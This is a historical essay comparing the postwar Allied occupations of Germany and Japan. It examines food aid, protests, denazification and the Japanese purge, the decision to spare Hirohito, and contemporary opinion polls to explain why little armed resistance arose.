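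Nobody in Washington had yet decided how much food to send. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American military government, said Congress and the American people would have to settle "how close to starvation" the Germans might come. *To Feed the Hungry* dates Truman's recognition of the crisis to February 1946. Clay had already announced a ration of 1,500 calories, starting on 12 November 1945, before he knew whether imports would support it. He probably did so more to raise spirits than because he thought a few hundred calories would make much difference.

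The ration held through one of the mildest winters on record, and the buried guns stayed in the ground. *Winter* credits the larger ration more than anything else with dispelling the Germans' fear of the season. By early March, however, the imported stocks would have lasted barely sixty more days, and the Americans had to cut the ration that spring, just after the British had cut theirs to about 1,000 calories. According to Papers Past's *Food Rationing in Germany*, the Soviet commander, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, supported a British proposal to feed all four zones from a single system, but the Allies never set one up.

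MacArthur worked under almost the same rule in Japan. The U.S. State Department's *Supply of Food for Civilian Relief in Japan* (1946) sets out a policy from the autumn of 1945 that let him import food only to supplement local supplies and prevent disease or unrest that would endanger his troops or permanently obstruct the occupation's aims. He was to make clear to the Japanese that he had no obligation to maintain any particular standard of living. How well they lived would depend partly on how thoroughly they gave up militarism and cooperated with the occupying forces. The policy also called for many of the people who had left the hungry cities to be kept in the countryside, where there was more food.

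### How much aid arrived, and when

From July 1946 the US Army paid for most relief through the Government Aid and Relief in Occupied Areas (GARIOA) fund. The sums below are rounded, except the British one, which is Knowles's figure for what the zone cost British taxpayers in one year.

| Aid | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GARIOA in western Germany | 1946–50 | About $1.6 billion |
| British spending on the British zone | 1946–47 | £80 million |
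| Marshall Plan in West Germany | 1948–52 | About $1.4 billion |
| GARIOA and a related recovery fund in Japan | 1946–51 | About $2 billion |

In the spring of 1946, Truman sent Herbert Hoover, the former president who had organised food relief in Europe after the First World War, to survey the world's food shortages. Hoover visited both Germany and Japan. He went back to Germany in February 1947 and called for more food and fewer restrictions on German industry. He also helped keep school meals going after the British and American zones merged their economies. German History in Documents and Images describes the ordinary meal as a 300-calorie bowl of soup, which children got without giving up ration coupons.

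Japan received no Marshall Plan money, and it paid heavily for its own occupation. In the first full budget year, housing, supplying and providing labor for the foreign troops took about a third of the Japanese government's spending. Japan may well have paid out more than it received in aid, though the comparison is rough because the yen had no single exchange rate until 1949. Those yen could not have replaced the aid, however. The government could print yen to pay carpenters at an American base, but it had almost no dollars to buy wheat.

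Yoshida, who became prime minister in May 1946, liked to recall that his officials had warned that millions would starve unless Japan imported 4.5 million tons of food. It got about 700,000 tons, and there was no famine. By his account, when MacArthur complained about the figures, he replied that if Japanese statistics had been any good, Japan would not have started the war. Officials asking for food had a reason to exaggerate, so their forecasts are poor evidence of how close the country was to starvation.

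The timing of aid is stronger evidence than its size against the claim that it won consent. GARIOA began more than a year after Germany's surrender. George Marshall proposed his plan in June 1947, and Congress funded it the following April, when western Germany had been free of insurgency for almost three years. Knowles, citing the economic historian Werner Abelshauser, adds that German recovery had begun before either the Marshall Plan or the currency reform of 1948. In Japan, a survey from November and December 1945, cited by the National WWII Museum, found 70 percent of respondents satisfied with the occupation. Some were surely being polite to the victors, but hardly any American food had reached Japan by then, so it cannot explain their satisfaction.

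Relief could still have mattered in the first winter, particularly in the American zone of Germany, where imports supported the higher ration. People may also have cooperated because they hoped food would come later. These claims are much more modest than the usual one about the Marshall Plan, and they fit the dates better.

Germans gave the occupiers little credit for their food. Weinreb (2012) notes that they remembered having enough to eat under the Third Reich, in contrast with the occupation. But many people in the American zone thought others had it worse. In a June 1947 survey reprinted in Merritt and Merritt's *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (1970), 41 percent thought rations were smallest in the Soviet zone, although on paper the lowest ration there was by then higher than the ration in the American zone. If comparison with the other zones made Germans more patient with the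 Americans, that comparison was based partly on rumour.

### Food May Day and the German strikes

Hungry people did protest. On 12 May 1946, demonstrators from a Tokyo suburb entered the palace grounds and demanded to see what was in the emperor's kitchens. A week later, about 250,000 people filled the plaza outside in a protest that became known as Food May Day. Shotaro Matsushima carried a placard written as a mock imperial rescript, in which the emperor announced that he was eating his fill and that his subjects could starve. Prosecutors charged him with insulting the throne. Other demonstrators staged a sit-in at the prime minister's residence.

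MacArthur warned the next day that he would act if the Japanese could not control disorderly minorities. He also released imported food, which helped feed the cities until the autumn harvest. The crowd had directed most of its anger at Japanese politicians and officials, who handed out the rations. It had asked them for rice and a different government, but had not asked the Americans to leave. Much the same was true of the general strike planned for February 1947, which MacArthur banned.

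In Germany the largest protests came after the terrible winter of 1946–47. Strikes and marches spread through the Ruhr in late March 1947 as towns failed to supply even the official ration, and on 3 April about 300,000 miners stopped work for a day. In a few towns, people broke windows and stoned British cars. More strikes followed in January 1948. German union leaders mostly tried to keep strikes short, because lost coal production left Germany with less coal to exchange for food.

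These protests took place where Germans were hungriest, and they brought out far more people than the Werwolf ever recruited. The strikers were organised and angry with the authorities, and some had presumably learned to use explosives in the mines or the army. They went on strike to get food, and then went back to work.

### Did hunger hold resistance down?

Early in 1947, British intelligence officers in Hamburg thought it would be reasonable to expect Germans to resist Allied rule if cold and hunger were not governing their behaviour. Biddiscombe takes a similar view, and recalls the maxim that the marginally well-off, rather than the desperate, make revolutions. The Ruhr miners fit that maxim fairly well, because they had much larger rations than their neighbours.

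The Hamburg officers were reporting from one hungry, badly bombed city in the coldest months of the occupation, and they were guessing at what well-fed Germans would do. Their view was the opposite of that of the officer in June 1945, who had expected hunger to lead Germans to start shooting. Both views are plausible, so neither is reliable without further evidence.

If hunger was keeping Germans from resisting, resistance should have grown as they ate better. In the summer of 1948 the currency reform filled the shops and the daily ration in the western zones rose to nearly 2,000 calories, but no insurgency followed. This test is imperfect because western Germans had other reasons to tolerate the Western armies by then, since the Soviet blockade of Berlin had begun and they were about to write a constitution.

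Farmers and townspeople make a better comparison because they lived under the same occupation at the same time. In the surveys that Merritt and Merritt report, half of the rural residents of the American zone said they had enough food to do their work well, compared with 9 percent of people in the cities. Villages and forests are also where guerrillas usually hide. If lack of food had prevented German resistance, a movement should have formed in rural Bavaria, but none did. Farmers were not too hungry to fight, although they too had little free time and some were making good money on the black market.

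Hunger does not convincingly explain the lack of resistance, which lasted through good harvests and bad. Many hungry townspeople were still active. Knowles describes workers taking time off to look for food in the countryside, and gangs climbed onto moving trains to throw down coal. These people had the energy to break the law together, at some risk. Hunger probably did reduce the time many adults had for politics of any kind, and it may have done more than that in Hamburg in February 1947.

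### Depending on the occupier for food

Hunger also made people depend on the occupiers, which may have mattered more than gratitude or weakness. German and Japanese farmers grew most of the food and sold a good deal of it illegally, but only the Allies could import grain, and in the cities those imports could keep a bad month from becoming a famine. The grain had to travel by rail, so a saboteur who blew up a bridge outside Essen in 1947 would have cut off his neighbours' bread and given them good reason to report him.

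Dependence on Allied food shipments helps explain why hungry people marched and went on strike instead of taking up arms. A demonstration could persuade MacArthur or the British to find more flour, but an armed campaign would have put the shipments at risk. American policy for Japan explicitly tied the standard of living to cooperation.

But controlling the food supply is not enough to keep a population quiet. The German occupiers of Poland also controlled rations, and in 1941 they allowed Poles in Warsaw about 700 calories a day. Poles survived on smuggled food and built one of the largest underground armies in Europe. They could not expect their occupiers to feed them properly even if they cooperated, while Germans and Japanese under Allied occupation could reasonably hope that the Allies would ship in grain.

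## Did removing or keeping the old officials reduce resistance?

Many of the officials who handed out rations in 1946 had done the same work during the war. The Allies needed such officials, even though they had served the governments the Allies had fought to destroy. In Japan, the Allies kept the government and gave it orders. In Germany, they did without a national government and dismissed so many former Nazis that some offices could barely function.

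Some argue that an occupier can weaken resistance in advance by removing officers, party leaders and policemen, because an underground movement needs organisers whom others will follow. Others favour leniency, because a dismissed official has a grievance and free time. If he keeps his salary and pension, or can hope to get them back, he has a reason to report plotters instead of joining them.

### Giving orders to a Japanese cabinet

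SCAP governed Japan indirectly, through the existing government and its officials. According to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, SCAP first sent directives to a Central Liaison Office in Tokyo, staffed by the Foreign Ministry. The government then passed instructions to governors and mayors, and American teams in the prefectures reported whether these officials had carried them out. At its peak in 1948, SCAP's civil headquarters had about 3,500 staff for a country of some 80 million people, and only about a quarter of them worked on the reforms.

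Japanese ministers had little power to refuse American orders. *Przebieg i skutki czystki politycznej w okupowanej Japonii* (Starecka, 2022), a Polish study of the purge in Japan, gives an early example. In October 1945 the home minister, Iwao Yamazaki, told the American army newspaper that the police would arrest anyone who demanded an end to the imperial system. MacArthur ordered the government to abolish the political police and release nearly 3,000 political prisoners. Prime Minister Higashikuni resigned because he feared this would lead to revolution, and by 9 October Kijuro Shidehara, a former diplomat, had replaced him. MacArthur had brought down the cabinet within days without Americans having to take over any ministry.

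MacArthur claimed in *Statement Issued by the Supreme Commander, Allied Forces in Japan (MacArthur)* (1945) that direct rule might have taken several million troops and would have required the Allies to replace hundreds of thousands of Japanese officials. Time noted that he had estimated 500,000 and then 400,000 troops before settling on 200,000. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation, by the Acting Secretary of State* (1945) records that Truman thought MacArthur's statement was incorrect and would do a great deal of damage.

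Keeping the old officials probably did reduce the number of troops needed to occupy Japan, but MacArthur's figure of "several million" is a poor measure of the reduction. Before the landings he had expected to need between 200,000 and 600,000 troops for the first six months. The "several million" figure made his achievement look greater, and he announced it to a public that wanted its soldiers home.

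### The decision not to try the emperor

Keeping the cabinet did not commit the Americans to keeping Hirohito. In a June 1945 poll, 77 percent of Americans wanted him severely punished, and several Allied governments later wanted him tried.

Brigadier General Bonner Fellers, MacArthur's military secretary, argued against trying the emperor in a memorandum of 2 October 1945. The Americans had used the emperor to disarm seven million soldiers, Fellers wrote, and the Japanese would regard a trial as a breach of faith. He predicted that the government would collapse, that "a general uprising would be inevitable", and that the Americans would then need a large expeditionary force and thousands of officials of their own.

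Washington had not yet decided whether to try Hirohito. On 29 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that the Emperor was not immune from trial, and that the question would probably come up once the occupation could manage without Hirohito. They told MacArthur to collect evidence in secret in the meantime. The blogger dancept1 (2021) reproduces their message in *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals*.

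MacArthur replied on 25 January 1946 with his warning about needing a million more troops. According to the National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower* (2003), he also reported that there was no evidence the emperor had committed war crimes. In the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, the historian Richard Frank calls the telegram disingenuous because there had been no real investigation. Frank thinks MacArthur had planned since before the surrender to blame the militarists and use the emperor to promote American reforms.

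Fellers's memorandum is not much better as evidence of what a trial would have caused. He predicted an uprising because the Japanese revered the throne, but he cited no reports of people preparing to revolt. His prediction was never tested, because the Allies did not try the emperor. He also thought the Japanese would put up with any other humiliation, and the ones the Allies imposed did not cause a revolt. The emperor publicly denied that he was a living god on 1 January 1946, the new constitution took away his political powers, and the Allies hanged his wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo, in December 1948.

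Fellers's prediction that the government would collapse is easier to believe than his prediction of an uprising. Japan's ministers had agreed to surrender largely because they thought the throne would survive. If the Americans had arrested Hirohito in the autumn of 1945, many of those ministers would probably have resigned, and replacing them would have been much harder than replacing Higashikuni. Officials might have stopped cooperating even if nobody had taken up arms.

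Acheson (1946) reported in an April telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain American Diplomatic and Consular Officers*, that the Far Eastern Commission, which oversaw Allied policy for Japan, had told SCAP to try war criminals but to take no action against the emperor without a special directive. The commission never issued one. Frank thinks the Americans were right to keep Hirohito until the surrender was secure and the danger of famine had passed, but should then have made him abdicate and accept responsibility for the war. An abdication in 1947 or 1948 would also have shown how much the peace still depended on him.

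### Ruling Germany without a government

After the Allies arrested Dönitz and his ministers in May 1945, they had no German cabinet to give orders to. Each commander governed his own zone, the American one through a military government that became the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS). The Americans could not run every town themselves, so their officers picked mayors, often after asking the local priest for names, and told them to get the water and the ration office working. By the autumn of 1945 the Americans had also appointed German premiers for the states in their zone.

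The Allies therefore ruled Germany directly at the top but largely through German officials below. A German farmer who needed a permit usually went to a German clerk, as a Japanese farmer went to a Japanese one, but the German clerk was more likely to be new to the job.

Competent replacements were scarce because about eight million people had belonged to the Nazi Party. In Aachen, the mayor's administration caused a scandal by employing party members, though Werwolf assassins later killed him for serving the Americans. General George Patton, the military governor of Bavaria, kept many Nazis in their posts and told reporters in September 1945 that the Nazi question was like an election fight between Democrats and Republicans. Eisenhower removed him from command of his army within weeks.

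Patton's remark exposed a disagreement about the Allies' aims. Rebecca Boehling, writing in 2011 for AICGS, an American institute for German studies, says some people took denazification to mean removing a few "outlaws" and leaving German institutions more or less intact. Others wanted to judge and penalize all but the nominal Nazis, and then take everyone except the major war criminals back into society.

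### Denazification step by step

Denazification began with arrests. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, a Bavarian historical institute, traces "automatic arrest" in the American zone to an Allied handbook of April 1945. Under the handbook, Allied troops were to detain anyone who held a listed rank or office, regardless of what that person had done. The Americans had interned more than 100,000 people by the end of 1945.

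Dolan, in *Isolating Nazism*, explains that the arrests were meant partly to find people suspected of atrocities and partly to neutralise possible threats to the occupation. The historian Andrew Beattie likewise finds that all four powers held people in camps without trial for both punitive and preventive reasons. His *Allied Internment Camps in Occupied Germany* shows that minor figures outnumbered senior ones in every zone. But the western camps held people of higher rank than the Soviet camps, and only the western camps held significant numbers of SS members.

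People outside the camps who held or wanted a responsible post had to fill in a questionnaire. Its 131 questions covered jobs, income, memberships, military service and how the person had voted in November 1932. Lying was a crime, and American officers could check the answers against the Nazi Party's membership cards, which the owner of a paper mill near Munich had saved from pulping. As a rule, anyone who had joined the party before May 1937 lost his post. From late September 1945, private firms in the American zone could employ party members only as ordinary labourers.

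The Americans soon had more questionnaires than they could read, and in March 1946 they handed the work to the Germans under the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism. Every adult in the American zone had to register, and a German public prosecutor decided whom to charge. AlliiertenMuseum, a Berlin museum about the Western powers, lists the law's five categories: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and exonerated persons. Tribunals of former resisters, trade unionists, judges and laymen heard the cases. According to German History in Documents and Images, qualified members were hard to find because so many lawyers and officials had been close to the Nazis.

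The accused had to disprove the charge. Friends, employers and priests wrote them testimonials, which Germans called "Persil certificates" after a washing powder. Major offenders could get up to ten years in a labour camp and lose their property. Lesser offenders went on probation, and followers usually paid a fine.

Two amnesties then removed most of the cases. In August 1946 the Americans exempted most people born after 1918, and around Christmas they exempted many poor and disabled people. Country Studies says that the tribunals had to hear simple cases first, and that prosecution became less severe over time. A minor party member whose case was heard early could therefore receive a heavier penalty than a more important one whose case took two years to prepare.

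### The purge in Japan

SCAP ordered the Japanese purge on 4 January 1946. The order listed seven groups, including war criminals, career soldiers, leaders of ultranationalist societies and governors of conquered territories. The seventh group was broad enough to cover almost anyone who had promoted aggression or helped suppress opponents of the military regime. People in senior public posts filled in a questionnaire about their careers between 1931 and 1945, and anyone who belonged to a listed group was removed automatically. Shidehara proposed a commission to examine the evidence against each person. General Courtney Whitney, the head of SCAP's Government Section, refused, saying that the purge was meant more as prevention than as punishment.

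The German figures in this table come from German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*, and the Japanese ones from Starecka.

| | American zone of Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| People liable or screened | 3,623,112 liable under the 1946 law | 717,415 screened |
| Outcome | 2,504,686 amnestied; 950,126 tribunal cases | 201,815 removed from office |
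| Who decided | German tribunals, under American supervision | Japanese committees, under SCAP's supervision |
| Penalties | Labour camp, confiscation, fines, loss of post | Exclusion from public posts |
| Reversal | Amnesties from 1946; right to reinstatement for most dismissed civil servants in 1951 | Most released in 1951, the rest in 1952 |

According to Starecka, denazification affected at least 2.5 percent of West Germans, while the purge affected 0.29 percent of the Japanese. One reason for the difference is that Japan never had a single party like the Nazis, with members throughout the state.

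The purge fell mainly on military men, who made up nearly 80 percent of those removed. Politicians made up another 16.5 percent, and the purge disqualified 83 percent of the members of the lower house of parliament. Bureaucrats made up only 0.9 percent, or about 1,800 people, most of them from the Home Ministry. The civil servants who had managed the war economy mostly stayed in the same offices. Time's *Japan* (1946) reported that when five of Shidehara's ministers had to resign, he replaced them with veteran conservatives and bureaucrats.

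In January 1947 the government extended the purge to local officials, the press and large companies. Mayors who took office before September 1945 could not stand in that spring's elections. The University of Pittsburgh's history of the occupation calls some purged mayors and school principals "victims of timing", because they would have escaped the purge had they left their posts a year earlier. Yoshida, by then prime minister, objected that the local men had little in common with the clique that had started the war. He compared a rule barring their relatives from office to the collective punishments of ancient China.

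SCAP also purged Yoshida's predecessor as party leader, Ichiro Hatoyama, whose Liberals had won the most seats in the April 1946 election. The order came on 4 May, a few hours before he was due to become prime minister. He later wrote in his diary that he had lost a seat he had held for thirty years with no chance to defend himself. His party accepted Yoshida as leader and formed a government under him less than three weeks later, without boycotting parliament or taking to the streets. *Occupation Authorities, the Hatoyama Purge* traces decades of rule by Yoshida's circle of former bureaucrats back to Hatoyama's purge.

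Most purged people regained their rights in 1951, and the rest regained them when the occupation ended. Hatoyama became prime minister in 1954. His foreign minister was Mamoru Shigemitsu, who had signed the surrender aboard the *Missouri* and then served a prison sentence for war crimes.

### Bombs at the tribunals

Denazification provoked some violence. On the evening of 19 October 1946, three bombs damaged buildings in the Stuttgart area. According to *Planted Bombs*, a newspaper report, the first exploded outside the denazification tribunal in Backnang. Nobody was hurt. General Clay thought Nazis who feared trial had been trying to destroy the tribunals' records, and said such incidents were to be expected once Germans took over denazification.

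Three months later an American military court sentenced Siegfried Kabus, a former SS sergeant, to death for attacking the Stuttgart police headquarters and a denazification court. Press' *German Sentenced to Death* (1947) reported that ten others received sentences of one to thirty years, and that most of them were young former members of the SS or the Hitler Youth.

If Clay was right about the motive, strict denazification gave people a new reason for violence. But the defendants' youth makes his explanation less certain. The August amnesty had covered most Germans their age, though not serious offenders, so some may have had little to fear from a tribunal. They could have targeted a tribunal simply because it was an easily reached symbol of the occupation.

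The tribunals would have been good targets for an insurgency. They sat in ordinary towns across the American zone, their members were Germans living among their neighbours, and they eventually handled nearly a million cases. But the attacks that Biddiscombe lists never stopped the system from working, and the difficulty of finding untainted judges slowed it more than the attacks did.

### Comparing the countries, the zones and the years

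Locking up potential resistance leaders cannot have been essential everywhere, because Japan saw no armed campaign without it. Most of the roughly 160,000 purged Japanese military men lived at home and were free to meet old comrades. They had training and a grievance, and SCAP had also cancelled most military pensions. The argument that strictness prevented resistance by removing its leaders is more plausible for Germany, where the western camps held many SS men during the first two years.

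The same evidence counts against those who thought a strict purge would cause a revolt. SCAP's intelligence section, G-2, opposed removing capable officials because it expected hostility and social chaos. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, later wrote that the purge had driven valuable people underground and could have had very unhealthy effects. Those effects did not appear in Japan, but critics of the removal of Baath Party members in Iraq after 2003 blame it for much of the insurgency there. G-2 may have reduced the danger in Japan a little by employing former army officers who knew about the Soviet Union.

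Comparing Germany's western zones should be more useful than comparing Germany with Japan, because people in those zones had lived under the same regime. German History in Documents and Images describes denazification as harshest in the American zone and most lenient in the French. Tribunals in the American zone put 2.5 percent of the people they examined in the two most serious categories, compared with 0.1 percent in the French zone. The exact gap means little because the zones collected their data differently. British figures for those categories are missing.

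If removing former Nazis more rigorously reduced resistance, the French should have had more trouble than the Americans, and Biddiscombe thinks they probably did. But the French were also harsher in other ways and supplied less food, which could equally explain the trouble. None of the three zones had an insurgency, and the level of violence differed little between them even though the Allies treated former Nazis very differently.

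The timing of events in Germany weakens the argument that leniency prevented resistance. Most of the dismissals and arrests came in 1945 and early 1946, before any amnesty, and those months were already quiet. A schoolteacher who had just lost his job could not have known that he would get it back in 1951. But the early removals cannot explain why peace continued after the internees went home and the dismissed officials returned to work.

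A combination of the two arguments fits the dates better. The Allies kept the most dangerous people out of power while the country was unsettled, then let nearly everyone back. Even before the amnesties, the tribunals gave a former Nazi some reason to stay out of trouble, because he was judged individually and could hope to be placed in a lighter category, such as "follower," if he wasn't caught with a hidden pistol. This may well have influenced people with careers to rebuild, but the approach would have looked just as successful if few of them had wanted to fight in the first place.

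There was little resistance under either direct rule in Germany or indirect rule in Japan, so neither form of rule was generally necessary to prevent it. The two systems had much in common below the national level, since local people ran the town halls, the ration offices and most of the police in both countries. That probably mattered more to ordinary people than whether the capital had a cabinet, and it meant that attacking the administration often meant attacking a neighbour.

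The German case does not show that MacArthur could safely have abolished the Japanese government in August 1945, when it still commanded millions of armed men. After they demobilised in October, he could probably have dismissed the whole cabinet without facing a war, but he would have had to find thousands of administrators who could read Japanese.

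## Did people accept the occupation or only put up with it?

Opinion polls are the best evidence of why people cooperated with the occupiers, because behaviour alone doesn't show their motives. A clerk who worked under American orders in 1946 might have welcomed the Americans, feared them or just needed the salary, and he would have acted much the same in each case. People may have been guarded because the occupiers were asking the questions, but many of their answers were not what the occupiers wanted to hear.

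### How the OMGUS surveys worked

In October 1945 the American military government in Germany set up an Opinion Survey Section under Frederick Williams, who had spent months questioning German prisoners of war in England. Many of his staff had worked on the bombing survey's morale interviews. The section carried out 72 major surveys in four years. The punched cards have disappeared, but 194 reports survive, and Merritt and Merritt summarise all of them.

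Germany was full of refugees and returning soldiers, but anyone who wanted to eat legally needed a ration card, so Williams's staff drew their samples from the ration lists. They chose communities, largely at random, and then took names from the lists at regular intervals. The first eight surveys covered between 331 and 466 people each, in about forty communities. By April 1947 a typical survey covered 3,000 people in 241 communities. The section worked in Bavaria, Hesse and Württemberg-Baden from the start and later added western Berlin and Bremen, so its results don't directly measure opinion in the other three zones.

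Americans who spoke fluent German did the first interviews, and Germans they had trained took over before the end of 1945. The interviewers visited people at home or at work, told them the military government was behind the survey, and promised them anonymity. Almost nobody refused, which Williams attributed to the "authority and prestige" of the occupying force. The low refusal rate helped make the sample representative, but people who felt they had to take part may not have felt free to answer honestly.

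Williams tested his method on the local elections of January 1946. His forecast of the turnout was closer than any other estimate that reached the military governor. This is good evidence that the sample was sound, but it doesn't show whether people answered more sensitive questions honestly, since few would have been afraid to say whether they planned to vote.

### Views of the Americans

In April 1946, 59 percent of people in the American zone said they did not regard foreign occupation as a national humiliation. In the spring and summer of 1947, 63 percent trusted the United States to treat Germany fairly. Only 45 percent had much trust in the British, 4 percent trusted the French and nobody trusted the Soviets. If they could have chosen their occupier, 84 percent would have picked the Americans.

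Those figures may not show acceptance, because people who preferred the Americans to the Soviets might still have preferred no occupier at all. Most people who were willing to guess in April 1946 expected the occupation to last at least ten years. Later that year, three-quarters of 188 community leaders expected the same, and about as many said the Americans should stay that long. Some of these leaders presumably owed their positions to the Americans, so they may have been more favourable to the occupation than their neighbours were.

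Other answers suggest resignation. In August 1947, 64 percent said they never thought about politics and preferred to leave it to others. Asked what they would do about an unpopular political measure, 61 percent would have taken no effective step. Merritt and Merritt point out that later studies did not find political participation in Germany unusually low by international standards, so the occupation may not have caused this passivity.

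Interviewers also asked people to choose between two governments. One offered "economic security and the possibility of a good income", and the other guaranteed free elections, free speech, a free press and religious freedom. From early 1947 to January 1949, about six in ten people in the zone chose security and about half as many chose freedom. People who preferred security could be patient with foreign rulers who brought prosperity, but in 1947 the Americans had brought very little. In western Berlin, 54 percent chose freedom in November 1948, during the blockade, so hardship did not always make people choose security.

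Satisfaction with how denazification was carried out fell quickly once the Americans had handed most of the work to German tribunals, from 57 percent in March 1946 to 34 percent in December and about one in six by January 1949. The most common complaint was that it treated minor party members too harshly compared with important ones. Two-thirds still thought it important to hold to account those who had furthered National Socialism, so people objected more to the procedure than to the principle.

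The surveys contain less direct evidence about fear of the occupiers. The most useful evidence comes from interviews with 162 community leaders in February 1946. The leaders disagreed about whether the Nazis or a similar group might one day try to seize power, but nearly all thought it could not happen while the occupation lasted. At least half expected the Allies to intervene immediately if anyone tried. They clearly regarded the foreign troops as a deterrent, though they also thought the Nazi years had taught everyone a lesson.

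More and more Germans feared another war. In August 1947, 44 percent of people in the zone expected one within ten years, and by the summer of 1948, after the Soviet blockade of Berlin had begun, 67 percent did. Some Werwolf members had welcomed the prospect of war, but it gave most Germans a reason to want American protection.

### "A good idea badly carried out"

Survey interviewers repeatedly asked whether National Socialism was "a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out." In November 1945, 53 percent of people in the American zone called it a good idea badly carried out. The figure fell to 42 percent in July 1946, rose to 55 percent by August 1947 and stayed near that level until 1949. Agreement with this view was highest among people under thirty, at 68 percent in August 1947.

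The question was crude because it offered only two answers, and even the favourable one contained a criticism. Someone who chose the favourable answer might have been thinking of full employment in the 1930s rather than conquest or murder. But answers to other questions also showed a good deal of Nazi belief. In a survey of about 1,500 people published in August 1946, a third said that Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans", and 18 percent said that only a dictator could create a strong nation.

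A more alarming figure from the same survey is probably unreliable. According to that figure, 37 percent thought it had been necessary for German security to exterminate Jews, Poles and other "non-Aryans". To give that answer, people had to disagree with a statement that the extermination "was not necessary", and the double negative could easily have confused them.

Committed Nazis were a much smaller group. In July 1945 the Allied Psychological Warfare Division put "indoctrinated Nazis" at 10 percent at most, according to its preliminary conclusions in U.S. State Department records. Merritt and Merritt's impression from all the surveys is that 15 to 18 percent of adults were unreconstructed Nazis just after the war, which would have meant roughly two million people in the American zone alone.

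Changed beliefs therefore cannot explain why Germany was quiet at first. Armed resistance had almost stopped by the summer of 1945, yet that autumn half the people in the American zone still approved of National Socialism as an idea. That proportion rose again in 1947, but no insurgency followed. Something else must have stopped sympathisers from acting on their beliefs.

In surveys from 1946 and 1947, 94 percent agreed that war does not pay and 90 percent that a civilian is worth no less than a soldier, while more than half did not reject the idea that some races are fitter to rule. One could reasonably argue that people's beliefs about war were the ones that mattered, and that these had changed. But it is easy to agree that war does not pay, and nobody had asked the same people in 1940. If they had changed their minds, it was probably because they had lost the war, so defeat would still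 be part of the explanation.

### Were people telling the truth?

In November 1948 Leo Crespi, by then head of the survey section, tested how much the military government's name affected the answers. He sent two sets of interviewers to separate samples of western Berliners. One set said they represented the military government, the other a German public opinion institute. Both asked the same political questions, many of which Crespi had chosen because he expected the answers to depend on who was asking.

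The two samples differed by more than chance would easily explain on about a third of the questions. The largest gap was 17 percentage points, and the average was less than 7. The gaps were widest on questions about American prestige and, to a lesser extent, militarism and National Socialism. Crespi suggested allowing a margin of ten points on such subjects.

Even that margin would not change the main finding. People who were afraid of the military government would have hidden sympathy for Nazism, so if the November 1945 figure of 53 percent was wrong, the true figure was probably higher. The favourable opinions about the Americans deserve more suspicion. Crespi also ran his experiment when Berliners were living on food that the Western Allies flew in. Nobody ran one like it in 1945, when people had more reason to be afraid.

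An earlier experiment suggests that many people were fairly frank. In April 1946, interviewers asked people whether they had agreed before the war that areas with large German minorities should become part of Germany. They told half the sample that this "was often said" and attributed the view to Hitler for the other half. People who were guarding their answers would probably have been less willing to admit agreeing with Hitler, but 39 percent did, compared with 36 percent for the anonymous version. In 1947 a third of respondents also told interviewers working for the Americans that the United States had hindered German reconstruction.

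German-run polls found somewhat more hostility. In August 1948 the independent Institut für Demoskopie found that 40 percent opposed denazification outright, and another 39 percent thought it necessary but badly done. In June 1950, 49 percent of those who had lived in the American zone recalled the occupation as unpleasant and 15 percent as pleasant. The rest had not noticed anything in particular. These answers were much less favourable than those about trust, but the questions were different, and memories of the hungry years may have influenced the replies.

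Ostrow, writing on a history journal's blog, argues that West German polling, especially in the 1950s, was partly meant to show foreigners how much the country had changed. Pollsters with that aim had little reason to exaggerate Nazi sympathies, which makes the sympathies they did find more credible.

### Polls in occupied Japan

The Japanese polls from the first year provide much less evidence, and they dealt more with the emperor and the constitution than with the Americans. A survey in late 1945, however, found that most Japanese were satisfied with the occupation.

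*Public Opinion On Constitutional Revision* (1946), a Mainichi Shimbun article that MacArthur's headquarters (SCAP) translated that February, reports that a Tokyo polling institute prepared 5,000 copies of a questionnaire. The questions covered how to revise the constitution, whether to keep the emperor system, and what to do about parliament and the Privy Council, which advised the throne. SCAP later published figures from a limited survey by the same institute, possibly this one.

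| Preferred role for the emperor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Moral figurehead only | 60.2 percent |
| Share political authority with parliament | 22.6 percent |
| Keep his old status | 12.6 percent |
| Replace him with an elected president | 4.6 percent |

People had some freedom to answer, because the emperor system was no longer a taboo subject. Mainichi Shimbun's *Elucidation of the Emperor System* (1946) reported that newspapers discussed it every day that January. But insulting the throne was still a crime, as the case of the man with the mock rescript showed in May, so some opponents of the monarchy may have kept quiet.

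If the figures are even roughly right, most respondents wanted something close to what the Americans were about to impose, an emperor without political power. They could accept the new order without giving up their attachment to the throne. In May 1946 the same newspaper published a poll of 2,000 mostly educated people about the draft constitution. About 85 percent approved of the emperor's place in it, and 70 percent thought its renunciation of war was necessary. SCAP's censors barred newspapers from revealing that Americans had written the draft, so many respondents may not have known they were judging the occupiers' work.

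SCAP's Civil Information and Education Section had its own opinion researchers, who advised Japanese pollsters on sampling and studied particular reforms, such as the redistribution of farmland. But a farmer could be happy with his new land and still want the Americans to leave. Under SCAP's censorship, newspapers could hardly have published a poll showing that their readers wanted this.

Later polls suggest that acceptance of the constitution was less firm than it had seemed in 1946. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, Japanese government polls in 1955–57 found about as many people in favour of revising it as against. The early polls had reached a narrower group, and people could want to revise the constitution without rejecting it. Even so, Japan had remained peaceful for a decade without a settled majority in support of its most important reform.

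### When opinion changed

German opinion of the Americans worsened before it improved. In November 1945, 70 percent of people in the American zone thought the United States had helped German reconstruction. That share fell to 44 percent in September 1946 and was about the same in August 1947, then rose to 55 percent in January 1948 and 63 percent that August. OMGUS's *Trends in German Public Opinion*, which covers most of this period, shows confidence recovering only after the announcement of Marshall Plan aid. The low point coincided with the bombs at the Stuttgart tribunals and the growth of veterans' groups, so discontent may have encouraged some of the violence.

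Opinion of National Socialism took much longer to change. When asked to choose between Nazism and communism, 19 percent of respondents picked Nazism in November 1945, and more than twice as many did in February 1949. Much of that increase probably came from dislike of the Soviet Union. Still, the military government was not pleased with its work. According to an official report quoted in Press' *German View of Nazi-ism* (1949), Germans had made little progress towards "positive values".

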